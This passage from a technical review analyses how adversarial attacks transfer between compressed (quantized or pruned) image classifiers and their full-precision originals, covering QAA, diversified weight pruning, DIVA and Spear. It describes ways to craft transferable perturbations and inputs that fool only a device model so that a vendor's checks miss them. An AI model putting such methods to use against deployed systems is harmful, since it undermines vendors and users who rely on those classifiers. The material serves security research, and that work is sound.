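Even so, "poor" transfer here means success rates between 77 and 90 percent. Adversarial inputs made on a 2-bit surrogate fooled the full-precision network of the same design 87.3 percent of the time for ResNet-34 and 91.8 percent for ResNet-18. The large perturbation budget partly explains this, since changes of 16/255 fool many models whether or not they are related.

#### Low-bit surrogates for another architecture

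When the surrogate and target had different architectures, attacks often transferred better from a 2-bit surrogate than from a 32-bit one. Attacks from the 2-bit ResNet-34 succeeded more often against every version of ResNet-18 than those from the 32-bit ResNet-34, and the average success rate was 93.5 percent compared with 85.7 percent. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, the average was 83.0 percent with the 2-bit surrogate and 79.2 percent with the 32-bit one.

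The advantage was small or absent against full-precision targets. The 2-bit ResNet-34 scored 2.2 points higher than the 32-bit one against the full-precision ResNet-18, but the 2-bit ResNet-18 scored 2.5 points lower than its 32-bit counterpart against the full-precision ResNet-34. It also did slightly worse against the 8-bit ResNet-34, contrary to the paper's claim of an advantage at every width below 32 bits. Most of the higher average came from success against low-precision targets.

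### Training one surrogate at several precisions

Quantization aware attack (QAA) is designed to keep the benefits of a low-bit surrogate without making the attack specific to one precision. An attacker could instead combine separate surrogates at several bit widths, but Yang and colleagues found that this took much more computation and succeeded less often.

QAA fine-tunes a single network. At each bit width q, the software rounds the same underlying weights w, using quantization settings β such as the scale. It then adds up the training losses and looks for weights that keep the sum small:

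min over w and β of Σ_q Σ_i L(f_q(xᵢ; w, β), yᵢ),

where f_q is the network at q bits, xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its correct label. The attack then runs this surrogate at different precisions while crafting each input. A change that works only because of where one set of rounding levels happens to fall will stop working when the precision changes, so the attack should favour changes that work at several widths.

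Training at every possible bit width would take a lot of computation and cause problems in the batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages collected during training. In ResNet-34, those averages differ so much between 2-bit and 32-bit training that a single set doesn't suit both, and training has difficulty converging. Yang and colleagues therefore limit the precisions they include, and their surrogate alternates between rounded and full-precision activations. Fine-tuning takes one pass through the training data.

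According to the QAA paper's abstract, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate on ImageNet, QAA beat the best earlier attack by 4.3 to 20.9 percentage points against ordinary full-precision targets, 8.7 to 15.5 points against adversarially trained targets, and 2.6 to 31.1 points against quantized targets. The paper's introduction gives a similar range for ordinary full-precision targets but puts the largest gain against quantized targets at only 11.8 points, so the 31.1-point figure deserves some caution.

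The gain against full-precision targets matters most for a server. A plain 2-bit surrogate had mixed results against those targets, so the improvement probably comes more from fine-tuning and attacking at several bit widths than from low precision alone. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who trains a surrogate without knowing the target's design. Someone who had extracted a low-bit model from a device would know more, and could try the same fine-tuning on the vendor's own weights.

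## Do attacks transfer between pruned models and their dense originals?

Attacks mostly transfer in both directions as long as the pruned model is about as accurate as the dense one. This was true of Hong and colleagues' ResNet50 and Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal networks, all with about half their weights pruned. At extreme sparsity, attacks crafted on the pruned model stop working on the original, but few vendors would ship a model that sparse because it makes too many mistakes.

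### Weight pruning from dense to very sparse

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues at Cambridge measured transfer across a wide range of densities. They used LeNet5, which has 431,000 parameters and classified 99.36 percent of handwritten digits correctly, and CifarNet, which has 1.3 million parameters and was 85.93 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. They removed individual weights by dynamic network surgery, which uses one threshold for pruning a weight and a higher one for restoring it. At each density they retrained the network, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and cutting it tenfold three times.

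Zhao and colleagues attacked the models with DeepFool and two iterative versions of the fast gradient method, IFGSM and IFGM. IFGSM steps along the signs of the gradient, like BIM. IFGM steps along the gradient itself, so it changes the most influential pixels the most. LeNet5 needed an IFGM step multiplier of 10, compared with 0.02 for CifarNet. They attribute this to LeNet5 classifying nearly every digit correctly, which makes its loss, and therefore its gradient, very small.

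The perturbation budget for IFGSM is unclear. The attack took 12 steps of size 0.02. The paper's algorithm appears to keep the result within 0.02 (about 5/255) of the original image, but the text describes a limit of 0.02 from the previous step. A per-step limit would allow a total change of up to 0.24 (61/255), which is enough to make any model misclassify many images.

With all three attacks, inputs crafted on moderately pruned networks worked well on the dense original, but those crafted on networks with densities near zero did not. When inputs crafted on the dense network were tested on pruned ones, adversarial accuracy rose slightly as density fell. It peaked at what Zhao and colleagues call the preferred density, the lowest at which the pruned network still matches the dense one's accuracy on clean images. Below that density, accuracy dropped quickly on both adversarial and clean images,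 so the drop in adversarial accuracy doesn't mean that attacks had begun to transfer better.

The paper's graph captions swap the colours that its text assigns to the two directions of transfer. The text is almost certainly right, because the curve it assigns to attacks on the dense network rises near zero density, where the pruned network's clean accuracy collapses. A curve for attacks on the pruned network could hardly rise there.

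The other contradiction concerns the main result. Zhao and colleagues write in their conclusion that attacks from "heavily pruned" models work against the dense baseline, but they report in their introduction and results that attacks from extremely sparse models fail. Both statements can be true if "heavily pruned" means sparse but still accurate.

### Why very sparse networks make poor surrogates

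Zhao and colleagues suggest that moderate pruning smooths the network's decision space by removing weights that have little effect. The gradient then follows the most important features, which the dense network also uses. A network with very few weights left has to classify images using other features, and an attack on those features may not affect the dense network.

The first-order account predicts much the same pattern. In the earlier single-layer example, pruning half the weights left a gradient cosine of 0.96, and pruning 99 percent would leave only 0.29. Over four random linear layers, these cosines fall to 0.86 and 0.007. Retraining will change the numbers, but the drop at high sparsity is far too large to depend on the details.

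Some of the failure may also come from how the researchers measured it. They report accuracy on test images, apparently including those that the sparse surrogate misclassifies without any attack. Depending on the software, DeepFool either returns such an image unchanged or pushes it away from a class that was already wrong, and neither result is likely to fool the dense network.

### Fixed-point rounding and clipping

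The same study quantized both networks by rounding weights and activations to fixed-point numbers, then retrained the networks. The 4-bit format had one integer bit, the 8-bit format had two, and the other formats had four. If one integer bit holds the sign, these formats cover ranges of about −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and −8 to 8.

Above 8 bits, the attacks worked about equally well in both directions whatever the precision. At lower precision, IFGSM and DeepFool became less effective in both directions on both networks. IFGSM lost only a little effectiveness, and Zhao and colleagues describe the protection as marginal. IFGM on LeNet5 was an exception to this pattern.

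Rounding weights to 4 bits is partly a form of pruning, because the levels are 1/8 apart and any weight smaller than 1/16 in magnitude becomes zero. In the 4-bit CifarNet, about 90 percent of the weights were zero or negative. If positive and negative weights were equally common, about 80 percent were exactly zero.

Fewer integer bits also mean more clipping. Suppose three pixels feed a unit with weights of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5. A format with a maximum of 0.875 clips these weights to 0.875, 0.875 and 0.5. An attacker who studies the clipped unit would treat the first two pixels as equally important, although the first matters 2.5 times as much in the original. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.90. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs would be unaffected on this unit, because clipping keeps the sign of each weight. But in a deeper network, each pixel's gradient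 is a sum over many paths, so clipping can change its sign.

An attack can succeed by driving one activation far above the others in its layer. If the number format clips that activation at a maximum value, the attacker has to find a subtler way to separate it from the rest.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to losing integer bits rather than fractional bits. Their results can't separate the two effects, because going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the integer bits from two to one and the fractional bits from six to three. The large share of zeros also makes weight clipping a doubtful cause. If most weights are smaller than 1/16, probably few are large enough to clip, so any effect of clipping more likely comes from the activations.

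DeepFool also had trouble fooling the quantized networks when it attacked them directly, probably because rounding absorbed its very small changes. So when a DeepFool input made on a quantized surrogate fails on the original, it may not have fooled the surrogate either.

### Filter pruning

Removing whole filters changes a network's structure more than zeroing scattered weights, so the results for weight pruning may not carry over to filter pruning. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested only whether attacks transfer from dense networks to filter-pruned ones. They trained four image classifiers, removed 10 to 50 percent of the filters using three criteria, and fine-tuned the pruned networks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for the dense networks and for copies with half their filters removed by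 the L2 criterion, which removes the filters with the smallest Euclidean length.

| Network | No attack, dense | No attack, pruned | DeepFool, dense | DeepFool, pruned | PGD, dense | PGD, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 79.2 | 80.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| ResNet50 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 37.1 | 33.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| VGG19 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 38.9 | 38.1 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

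Vora and colleagues conclude that filter pruning neither helps nor harms robustness. But the PGD results are weak evidence either way, because the budget was 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is more than nine times the usual 8/255, and the BIM budget of 1 would let the attack replace the image with any other. Both attacks left every dense network less than 10 percent accurate, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, so a modest difference in transfer would not have shown up.

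A difference could have shown more easily with DeepFool, but its changes to the inputs were probably large enough to fool most models, whether or not they shared weights with the source network. Inputs crafted on DenseNet121 reduced accuracy to 36.9 percent on the dense ResNet50 and 38.9 percent on the dense VGG19, almost exactly as low as inputs crafted on those networks' own architectures did. DeepFool usually makes tiny changes that stop just past one network's decision boundary, and these shouldn't lower the accuracy of unrelated networks this much.

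The Carlini-Wagner attack did affect related networks more than unrelated ones. Inputs generated on ResNet50 lowered the accuracy of the dense ResNet50 by 9.8 points, and that of the copies with 10 and 50 percent of their filters removed by 9.2 and 10.0 points. The same inputs lowered the accuracy of the other three architectures, dense or half-pruned, by no more than 2 points. The attack was weak even on ResNet50, but its effect transferred almost fully to the pruned copies.

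It is also unclear whether the adversarial inputs in these tests were crafted on the dense networks being tested or on separate surrogates. In their threat model, Vora and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a separate surrogate on the same data, but they label their tables as if the inputs came from the dense network they tested. Some results fit a separate surrogate better. An attack should normally do the most damage to the network it was crafted on, but on CIFAR-100, AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) left the dense ResNet50 11.7 percent accurate and its L2-pruned copies only 1.2 to 3.6 percent accurate.

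#### Fine-tuning and the CIFAR-100 results

On CIFAR-100, DeepFool inputs were clearly less effective against the pruned networks. Fine-tuning had raised the clean accuracy of several of these networks by up to 12 points, so comparing accuracies under attack would overstate the effect. The table instead shows the percentage of its clean accuracy that each network lost under attack, based on the results for L2 filter pruning.

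| Network | Dense | 10% of filters removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 73 | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| MobileNet | 59 | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| ResNet50 | 49 | 25 | 27 | 28 |

Nearly all of the drop came with the first 10 percent of filters removed, and removing another 40 percent made little difference. If missing filters were blocking the attack, its effect should have kept falling. Fine-tuning is a more likely cause, since every pruned network went through it. Vora and colleagues also connect the change to fine-tuning, and note that the 10 percent setting involves little else. The dense networks had trained for only 10 passes through the data, so they still had much to learn.

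Retraining was also the most likely explanation for the gap on ImageNet between the 8-bit models of Hong and colleagues and those of Hao and colleagues. A control using a dense network fine-tuned for equally long would settle the question here, but Vora and colleagues did not report one.

### Sensitive directions in prunable networks

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why networks that suit filter pruning may be easier to attack. When a few neurons or filters hold most of a network's total weight, many of the others can be removed safely, but this concentration also makes the network more sensitive to changes in certain directions.

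Sparsity can raise or lower a layer's sensitivity to an attack, depending on whether it removes whole neurons or weights within each neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons and four inputs, and all 16 weights are 0.5. If an attacker moves every input by 0.01, each neuron's output moves by up to 0.02. If one neuron instead has four weights of 1 and the other three neurons have only zeros, the sum of the squared weights is still 4 and those three neurons can be removed, but the remaining output can move by 0.04, twice as much as before. If each neuron instead has a single weight of 1, the sum of squares is again 4 and 12 of the 16 weights are zero, but no output can move by more than 0.01, half as much as in the original layer.

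Barsbey and colleagues prove a general version. For a layer W with h neurons and h inputs,

‖W‖∞ ≤ [(1 − ε_ν) / (1 − β_ν)] · [(√(h·k_r) + h·ε_r) / k_ν] · ‖W‖_F.

The left side is the most that any output can move when no input moves by more than 1. On the right, k_ν is the number of dominant neurons, ε_ν is the share of the total weight held by the others, and β_ν measures how unequal the dominant neurons are. Within each neuron, k_r is the number of dominant weights and ε_r is the relative size of the rest. The last factor, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. With the other quantities fixed, this upper bound rises when there are fewer dominant neurons and falls when there are fewer dominant weights in each neuron.

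The experiments mostly agreed with the bound. Barsbey and colleagues added terms to the training loss to make networks more prunable, and mostly tested them before pruning so that the pruning procedure wouldn't affect the comparison. As filters became more prunable, accuracy on adversarial inputs fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, although some convolutional networks first became slightly more robust. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not eliminate this decline. A penalty that encourages scattered zeros partly offset the loss of robustness from neuron sparsity, as the bound predicts.

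The theory also predicts that a single perturbation along a sensitive direction created by a few dominant neurons should work on many images, because that direction does not depend on the image. In fully connected networks, making neurons more prunable did increase vulnerability to these universal perturbations. Scaling up all the weights made the networks more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to individual images, but not to universal ones.

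These findings concern robustness to direct attack. A universal perturbation transfers between images, which is different from transferring between models. The study's "transfer learning" experiments don't test transfer between models either. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer, retrained that layer for CIFAR-10, and found that the vulnerability remained.

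The theory suggests a reason for attacks to transfer between a filter-pruned model and its original. Filter pruning keeps the dominant filters, so both models should share the sensitive directions those filters create, at least until fine-tuning changes them. The experiments on direct attacks can't confirm this inference.

### Many pruned copies as one surrogate

Pruning can also help an attacker. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (Wang, Wu and Chen, 2022) uses randomly pruned copies of ordinary networks to craft targeted attacks that transfer to other architectures.

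Diversified weight pruning (DWP) marks the smallest 70 percent of a dense network's weights as prunable. At each step of the attack, it removes each prunable weight with a probability of one half and computes the gradient on the resulting copy. Each copy therefore lacks about 35 percent of the weights but always keeps the largest 30 percent. DWP does not retrain the copies, and it needs almost no extra memory because it discards each copy before making the next.

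Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images with perturbations of up to 16/255, running 100 steps and averaging gradients from several networks. They compared DWP with a baseline that already combined momentum with three ways of varying or smoothing the gradients. The entries are targeted success rates in percent.

| Target | Baseline | Baseline with DWP |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary convolutional networks, average | 76.7 | 81.3 |
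| Two adversarially trained networks, average | 34.7 | 52.2 |
| Seven networks of other kinds, average | 27.8 | 38.5 |
| Google Cloud Vision, 100 images | 27 | 50 |

In the first row, the attacker used three of the four networks as surrogates and the fourth as the target. The gain was 10.1 points against VGG-16 but only 1.6 against ResNet-50. Ghost Networks, an earlier method that drops activations at random, regardless of their importance, averaged 76.6 percent, no better than the baseline. This supports the idea that protecting the large weights matters. DWP's success rate never exceeded 0.3 percent against networks that had gone through a stronger form of adversarial training.

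#### Reconciling this with the poor single surrogate

Zhao and colleagues found that a very sparse network is a poor surrogate, but DWP's pruned copies still improve an attack, partly because they are not very sparse. Wang and colleagues varied the share of weights that could be pruned and found that average attack success peaked at 70 percent, which removes 35 percent of the weights. At higher shares, the copies became unreliable and success fell, as expected from Zhao and colleagues' results.

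Wang and colleagues made five pruned copies of each of four networks and crafted an adversarial perturbation on each copy. The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another, even when the copies came from the same network. This suggests that a perturbation's direction depends mostly on the particular copy it was crafted on, though they checked only ten images.

A simple model shows how such copies can still be useful together. Suppose each copy's gradient is the sum of a part that all copies share and an unrelated error, and let ρ be the cosine between the gradients of any two copies. The average of N gradients then has a cosine with the shared direction of

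√(Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0.05, a single copy has a cosine of 0.22 with the shared direction, and the average of 100 copies has one of 0.92. The real attack is more complicated because the image changes at every step and the attack uses only the signs of the accumulated gradients. Still, errors that differ from step to step tend to cancel, whereas a single pruned surrogate repeats the same errors throughout the attack.

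The two studies also attacked different targets. Zhao and colleagues attacked the dense original of the pruned network, for which the best possible surrogate is the original itself. Wang and colleagues attacked other architectures. A dense surrogate for those has errors of its own, and random pruning keeps the attack from depending on them. Wang and colleagues' success rates therefore don't show how well DWP would work for someone who has extracted a pruned model from a device and wants to attack the dense original on the server. That attacker can't restore the missing weights but could prune the remaining ones at random in the same way.

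## Is transfer equally strong in both directions?

Transfer is about equally strong in both directions when the only change is rounding the model to 8 bits, as Rehman and Shafique found for EEGNet. At lower precision, or after retraining, one direction can be much stronger. The stronger direction varies between studies and often depends on how well the attack works on the surrogate.

### Why aligned gradients don't guarantee equal transfer

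Transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but success also depends on how far the input is from the target's boundary, which the target's margin and gradient size determine. Suppose models A and B have a gradient cosine of 0.6, the perturbation budget is 1, and the input is 0.5 from A's boundary and 0.7 from B's. A direct attack fools either model. A transferred attack moves the input only 0.6 towards the target's boundary, which is enough to fool A but not B.

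If an attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, transfer can be unequal even when the two models' gradients are parallel. An input that has just crossed the farther boundary has also crossed the nearer one, but the reverse isn't true. *David and Goliath* reports that quantization moves the boundary farther away, so these attacks should transfer better from the quantized model to the original than in the other direction. This fits the study's finding that DeepFool inputs crafted on the full-precision model mostly failed on the int8 version.

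The similarity between two models' decision boundaries is symmetric, so some researchers have taken unequal transfer as evidence that similar boundaries can't explain transfer. Katzir and Elovici answer that whether an adversarial input succeeds depends on which side of the target's boundary it lands on. Attacking one model produces different inputs from attacking the other, so the success rates in the two directions can differ.

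In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) tested how gradient size affects transfer. They trained pairs of LeNet digit classifiers from the same starting weights, giving one network a gradient size of 0.1 and the other a larger one. They attacked the networks with an iterative version of FGSM. The table gives average transfer rates, in percent, over ten pairs.

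| Gradient size of the steeper network | From flatter to steeper | From steeper to flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 83 | 56 |
| 3.0 | 78 | 28 |
| 5.0 | 76 | 18 |
| 7.0 | 77 | 14 |

The steeper network was the easier target, as the first-order account predicts. Contrary to that account, the surrogate's gradient size also mattered. Transfer to the flatter network fell from 82 to 14 percent as the surrogate became steeper, even though the flatter network's gradient stayed at 0.1. Steep networks therefore seem to be poor surrogates as well as easy targets. Adam and colleagues did not report the cosines for these pairs, so worse alignment may explain part of the fall.

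#### The surrogate's smoothness

Demontis and colleagues identify two main factors in transfer, the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A complex surrogate may have a rough loss surface, so its gradient reflects local bumps that the target doesn't share. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that this roughness weakens transfer. They also found that, among digit classifiers, adversarial inputs transferred from networks with two hidden layers to networks with eight hidden layers 49 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the other direction.

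Two later studies support the idea that smoothness matters alongside gradient alignment. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found in a regression that gradient similarity and curvature both significantly predicted the target's accuracy under attack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes a trade-off between smoothness and alignment, in which adversarial training can make a surrogate smoother but turn its gradients away from the target's.

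It is hard to generalize about which kind of network makes the better surrogate. On ImageNet photographs that every model had classified correctly, Wu and colleagues' iterative attack transferred from ResNet18 to VGG13 58 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the time in reverse. In *TREND*'s CIFAR-10 tests, however, attacks transferred more often from VGG networks to ResNets than in reverse. The two studies also measured transfer differently, since *TREND* counted only inputs that had fooled the surrogate.

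#### The attack's settings

An attack's settings can also make transfer stronger in one direction. In *TREND*, for example, Carlini-Wagner inputs with a confidence setting κ of 30 transferred from SGD-trained to Adam-trained ResNet18 networks 88 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of the time in the other direction. With PGD, the rates were 92 and 95 percent.

The Carlini-Wagner attack measures κ, the lead it requires, in the surrogate's raw scores. It reached that lead on the Adam-trained networks with an average L2 change of 0.27, compared with 0.99 on the SGD-trained networks, whereas PGD changed images by about 1.4 on both. The smaller Carlini-Wagner changes from the Adam-trained networks rarely fooled the other networks. If a compressed model's scores are on a different scale from the original's, a test with a fixed κ could show the same kind of gap.

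### Rounded inputs, weights and activations

*TREND* found its clearest asymmetry among compressed models when it rounded the inputs. The study trained ResNet18 networks on images with 1 to 8 bits per colour value and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Attacks transferred far more easily from the network with 2-bit inputs to other networks than in the reverse direction. The same asymmetry was weaker with 4-bit inputs and with halftoning, which represents shades of colour as patterns of dots.

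The asymmetry probably arises because rounding a target's inputs removes much of an attack before the network processes them. With 2-bit inputs, there are four levels, each covering about 64 of the usual 256 steps. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 steps moves a value to a different level at most about one time in eight. The values that do change level jump by 64 steps, but most of the attacker's pattern is lost. A full-precision target doesn't round its inputs this way, so changes crafted on the 2-bit surrogate reach it intact. At 4 bits, each level covers 16 steps and about half of the changes remain after rounding, which would explain the smaller asymmetry.

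The protection reduces accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network was 93.3 percent accurate, while networks with 2-bit and 1-bit inputs were 88.2 and 78.3 percent accurate. Using 8-bit inputs did not reduce accuracy, but their levels are so fine that quantization does not remove a change of 8 steps.

Rounding the weights or activations produced no consistent pattern. *TREND* tested both at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits and found it difficult to make general recommendations because the results depended so heavily on the dataset and architecture. The activation results are also hard to attribute to rounding because, as with Shrestha and Großmann's 16-bit networks, something other than coarse rounding had changed the model. On CIFAR-100, the network with 16-bit activations was already 6.6 points less accurate than the full-precision one, and going down to 1 bit lowered accuracy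 by only another 5.9 points.

### Universal perturbations

In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) compared quantized and pruned versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They crafted one universal perturbation for each network, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on all the others. They measured the universal evasion rate, which is the share of images that the target misclassifies with the perturbation added, including images it also misclassifies without the perturbation.

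The quantized networks had 2-, 3- or 4-bit weights and activations, except for 8 bits in the first and last layers. On CIFAR-10, perturbations crafted on these networks reached evasion rates of about 54 to 63 percent against the networks they came from. Perturbations from the full-precision network, or from copies pruned after training, reached 67 percent or more against the same quantized networks. In the other direction, Matachana and colleagues describe the quantized networks' perturbations as having a limited effect on the full-precision and pruned networks.

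A direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. Here the direct attack did worse, so the transfer efficiency would be above 1. Matachana and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which stopped the attack from finding a strong perturbation on the quantized network. The same problem can explain the weak transfer from the quantized network to the full-precision one, since a perturbation that is weak on the network used to create it tends to be weak on other networks too.

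Yang and colleagues used the same quantizer on ImageNet and found the opposite asymmetry. Attacks transferred better from the 2-bit ResNet-34 to the full-precision version than in reverse. But their attack crafted a separate perturbation for each image, had a larger budget, and fooled the 2-bit surrogate every time. Together, the two studies suggest that low precision doesn't by itself favour one direction, and that a quantized network can be a good surrogate when the attack works well on it.

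On SVHN, Matachana and colleagues found that quantization made little difference to robustness against universal perturbations. They saw no sign that the quantized networks were better at resisting perturbations generated from those same networks.

#### Pruning after training and during training

Transfer from the pruned networks depended on when they were pruned. For post-training pruning, Matachana and colleagues removed the 30 percent of neurons with the lowest average activation from one block of the trained network, then fine-tuned what remained. Perturbations from these networks harmed the full-precision network as much as its own perturbation did.

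Soft filter pruning sets a network's weakest filters to zero after each pass through the training data, but lets them grow back during the next pass. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from a network pruned this way were only about half as harmful to the full-precision network. Transfer in the other direction was also weak. Matachana and colleagues conclude that pruning during training leads a network to learn different features. However, they had no second full-precision network as a control, so separate training could explain some or all of the difference.

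The soft-pruned network was also much less accurate than the original on CIFAR-10 (79.5 percent versus 94.0 percent). That is a surprisingly large loss for a method that supposedly removed 10 percent of the filters, but the paper gives the pruning rate as 0.9, which by its own definition would mean removing 90 percent.

On SVHN, soft filter pruning lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the pruned network's perturbations transferred. They stopped transferring only when training also used mixup, which blends pairs of images, or cutout, which blanks out part of each image. The change in training data is therefore a more likely cause of the failed transfer on SVHN than the pruning.

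### Inputs that fool only the compressed model

An attacker may want an attack not to transfer, so that the vendor won't detect it by checking the original model. Hao and colleagues designed an attack called DIVA for this purpose. It lowers the compressed model's confidence in the correct class while keeping the original's confidence high.

The table shows how often the attack fooled the int8 model while the original remained correct. The ranges cover the study's three ImageNet classifiers.

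| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DIVA, with access to both models | 92.3–97.0% |
| DIVA, with access to the int8 model only | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA, with access to neither model | 30.3–77.2% |
| Ordinary PGD on the int8 model | 30.2–50.9% |

An attacker who had only the int8 model trained a full-precision model to imitate it and used that model in place of the original. With access to both models, DIVA tried to fool the int8 versions while keeping the originals correct. It fooled the int8 versions 95.1 to 97.0 percent of the time, counting cases whether or not the original stayed correct. This was only slightly less often than PGD, by at most 3.6 points.

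These results show that, close to almost every test image, there are points where the int8 model is wrong and the original is right. Hao and colleagues attribute this to compression making the decision boundaries coarser. But the success rates don't show that the two models' boundaries are far apart, or that an ordinary attack would land between them.

The first-order account suggests that two models can share nearly all ordinary attacks, yet an attacker could still easily find inputs that fool the compressed model but not the original. Suppose their gradients have a cosine of 0.998, as Rehman and Shafique measured for EEGNet. A step perpendicular to the original's gradient leaves the original's loss unchanged, but raises the compressed model's loss by up to √(1 − 0.998²), or 6 percent, of what a direct attack achieves. The attacker would therefore need about 16 times the budget of the smallest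 direct attack. In *David and Goliath*, DeepFool fooled most CIFAR-10 images with a typical change of 0.4 steps per colour value, so a budget of 8/255, which allows 20 times as much, could be enough. This is only a rough estimate because it ignores curvature.

Adversarial training made it much harder to fool the quantized copy without also fooling the original. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD fooled only the copy on 10.5 percent of images, and DIVA did so on 12.8 percent at one setting. Hao and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points over PGD at the best setting. They suggest that adversarial training shrinks the region where the models disagree. Another possible reason is that fooling a robust model uses more of the perturbation budget, leaving less for keeping the original correct.

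Hao and colleagues' int8 models drifted from their originals during retraining, which probably also made them easier to fool without fooling the originals. The original ResNet50 correctly classified 1,510 clean images that the int8 version got wrong, and the reverse happened with 925. Their pruned models had drifted further. On 17.1 to 33.5 percent of images, either the pruned model or its original was right, but not both. DIVA succeeded at least 97.8 percent of the time against the pruned models, and ordinary PGD came much closer to DIVA's success rate than it had on the int8 models. This means that many PGD inputs crafted on the pruned models failed to transfer to the originals. By contrast, PGD inputs crafted on Hong and colleagues' half-pruned ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 transferred completely.

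An attack can fool a quantized model without fooling the original, even when the two have similar overall accuracy. In a face-recognition test with 150 people, the original was 99.4 percent accurate and the int8 version 99.0 percent. The DIVA attack fooled the int8 version but not the original on 98 percent of the images.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spear*, pursued the same goal by training a neural network to generate the perturbations. They report that on pruned, 8-bit and 4-bit image classifiers, it reduced accuracy at least about as much as standard attacks did, with only a trivial effect on the dense originals. In a test on object detectors with a perturbation budget of 0.1, it lowered the average precision of an int8 Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, to 33.1, compared with 35.6 for PGD. But they list no result for the same attack on the dense detector,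 so this experiment doesn't show whether the dense detector was largely unaffected.

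## When do a quantized model's gradients mislead someone who uses it as a surrogate?

A quantized model's gradients are most misleading when its weights or activations are 1-bit. At 8 bits, they can be nearly as useful as the full-precision model's gradients. When an attack on an 8-bit model fails, the cause is often how the attack software gets the gradients. A transfer test that uses inputs from a failed attack can make the full-precision model look safer than it is.

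### Slopes of rounded functions

Suppose a model rounds an activation to the nearest 0.1, and an attacker estimates the slope by moving the value 0.01 in each direction. At 0.43, the trial values 0.42 and 0.44 both round to 0.4, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.449, the trial values 0.439 and 0.459 round to 0.4 and 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1/0.02 = 5. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 at both points.

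These errors cancel on average over many values. Trial moves of 0.05 would avoid them, because each would cross exactly one edge and give a slope of 1. But an attacker changes pixels rather than activations. Each pixel can affect thousands of activations, each with its own distance to the next edge, so no single trial move works for all of them.

Computing the exact derivative doesn't help either, because it is zero almost everywhere. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

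### The bias of the straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator (STE) gives the attacker a usable gradient by treating the rounding as if its slope were 1. That is the correct average slope over any range as wide as one rounding step. At 8 bits the steps are narrow, so the average is a good guide to what happens near the original input. At 1 bit, an activation can only be −1 or 1, and the estimator averages over the whole range from −1 to 1, although a small attack may cover only a tenth of it.

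The straight-through estimator (STE) can point an attacker in the wrong direction, as a network with two units shows. Both units take the same input x. Unit A outputs 1 if x is at least 0.1, and unit B outputs 1 if x is at least 0.9. Otherwise each outputs −1. The network's score is A − 2B, which is 1 at x = 0. The STE gives both units a slope of 1, so it estimates the score's slope as 1 − 2 = −1, and an attacker who wants a higher score lowers x. With a budget of 0.2, lowering x leaves the score unchanged, while raising x by 0.2 would flip A and increase the score to 3. The estimate is misleading because it counts B at full weight even though B can't flip within the budget.

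Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, show a similar mismatch in a network with three hidden layers of 30 units, whose weights and activations were all −1 or 1. They varied one input and plotted the scores of two classes, then did the same for the smooth version of the network used to compute FGSM's gradients. The smooth version replaces each jump between −1 and 1 with a ramp. The two plots differed so much that the smooth version's gradient gave little information about the real network. The plots may overstate the mismatch for other attacks, because this smooth version also removes the jumps from the forward pass, where the usual straight-through estimator (STE) keeps them.

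The same researchers also checked whether the gradients missed adversarial inputs. On small networks, an exact solver can find the best possible perturbation, and it did better than iterative FGSM. The solver was too slow for larger networks, so they wrote IProp, which picks a pattern of activations in the last hidden layer that would favour the wrong class, then works backwards one layer at a time to find an input that produces it. IProp compared favourably with FGSM on small images of handwritten digits and clothing.

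A better estimator could reduce the bias. *Estimator Meets Equilibrium Perspective* (2023) replaces the straight line with a power function for training binary networks, and balances low estimator error against stable gradients. The two goals conflict because a curve that follows the jump more closely is also steeper at the jump and flatter away from it, which makes the gradients less stable.

### Very large logits

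*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) traces part of the masking in binarized networks to the size of the logits, the model's raw class scores, rather than to rounding. Weights of −1 and 1 produce much larger sums than typical small weights do. In networks with 64 filters in the first layer, this made the logits about four times as large as in full-precision networks.

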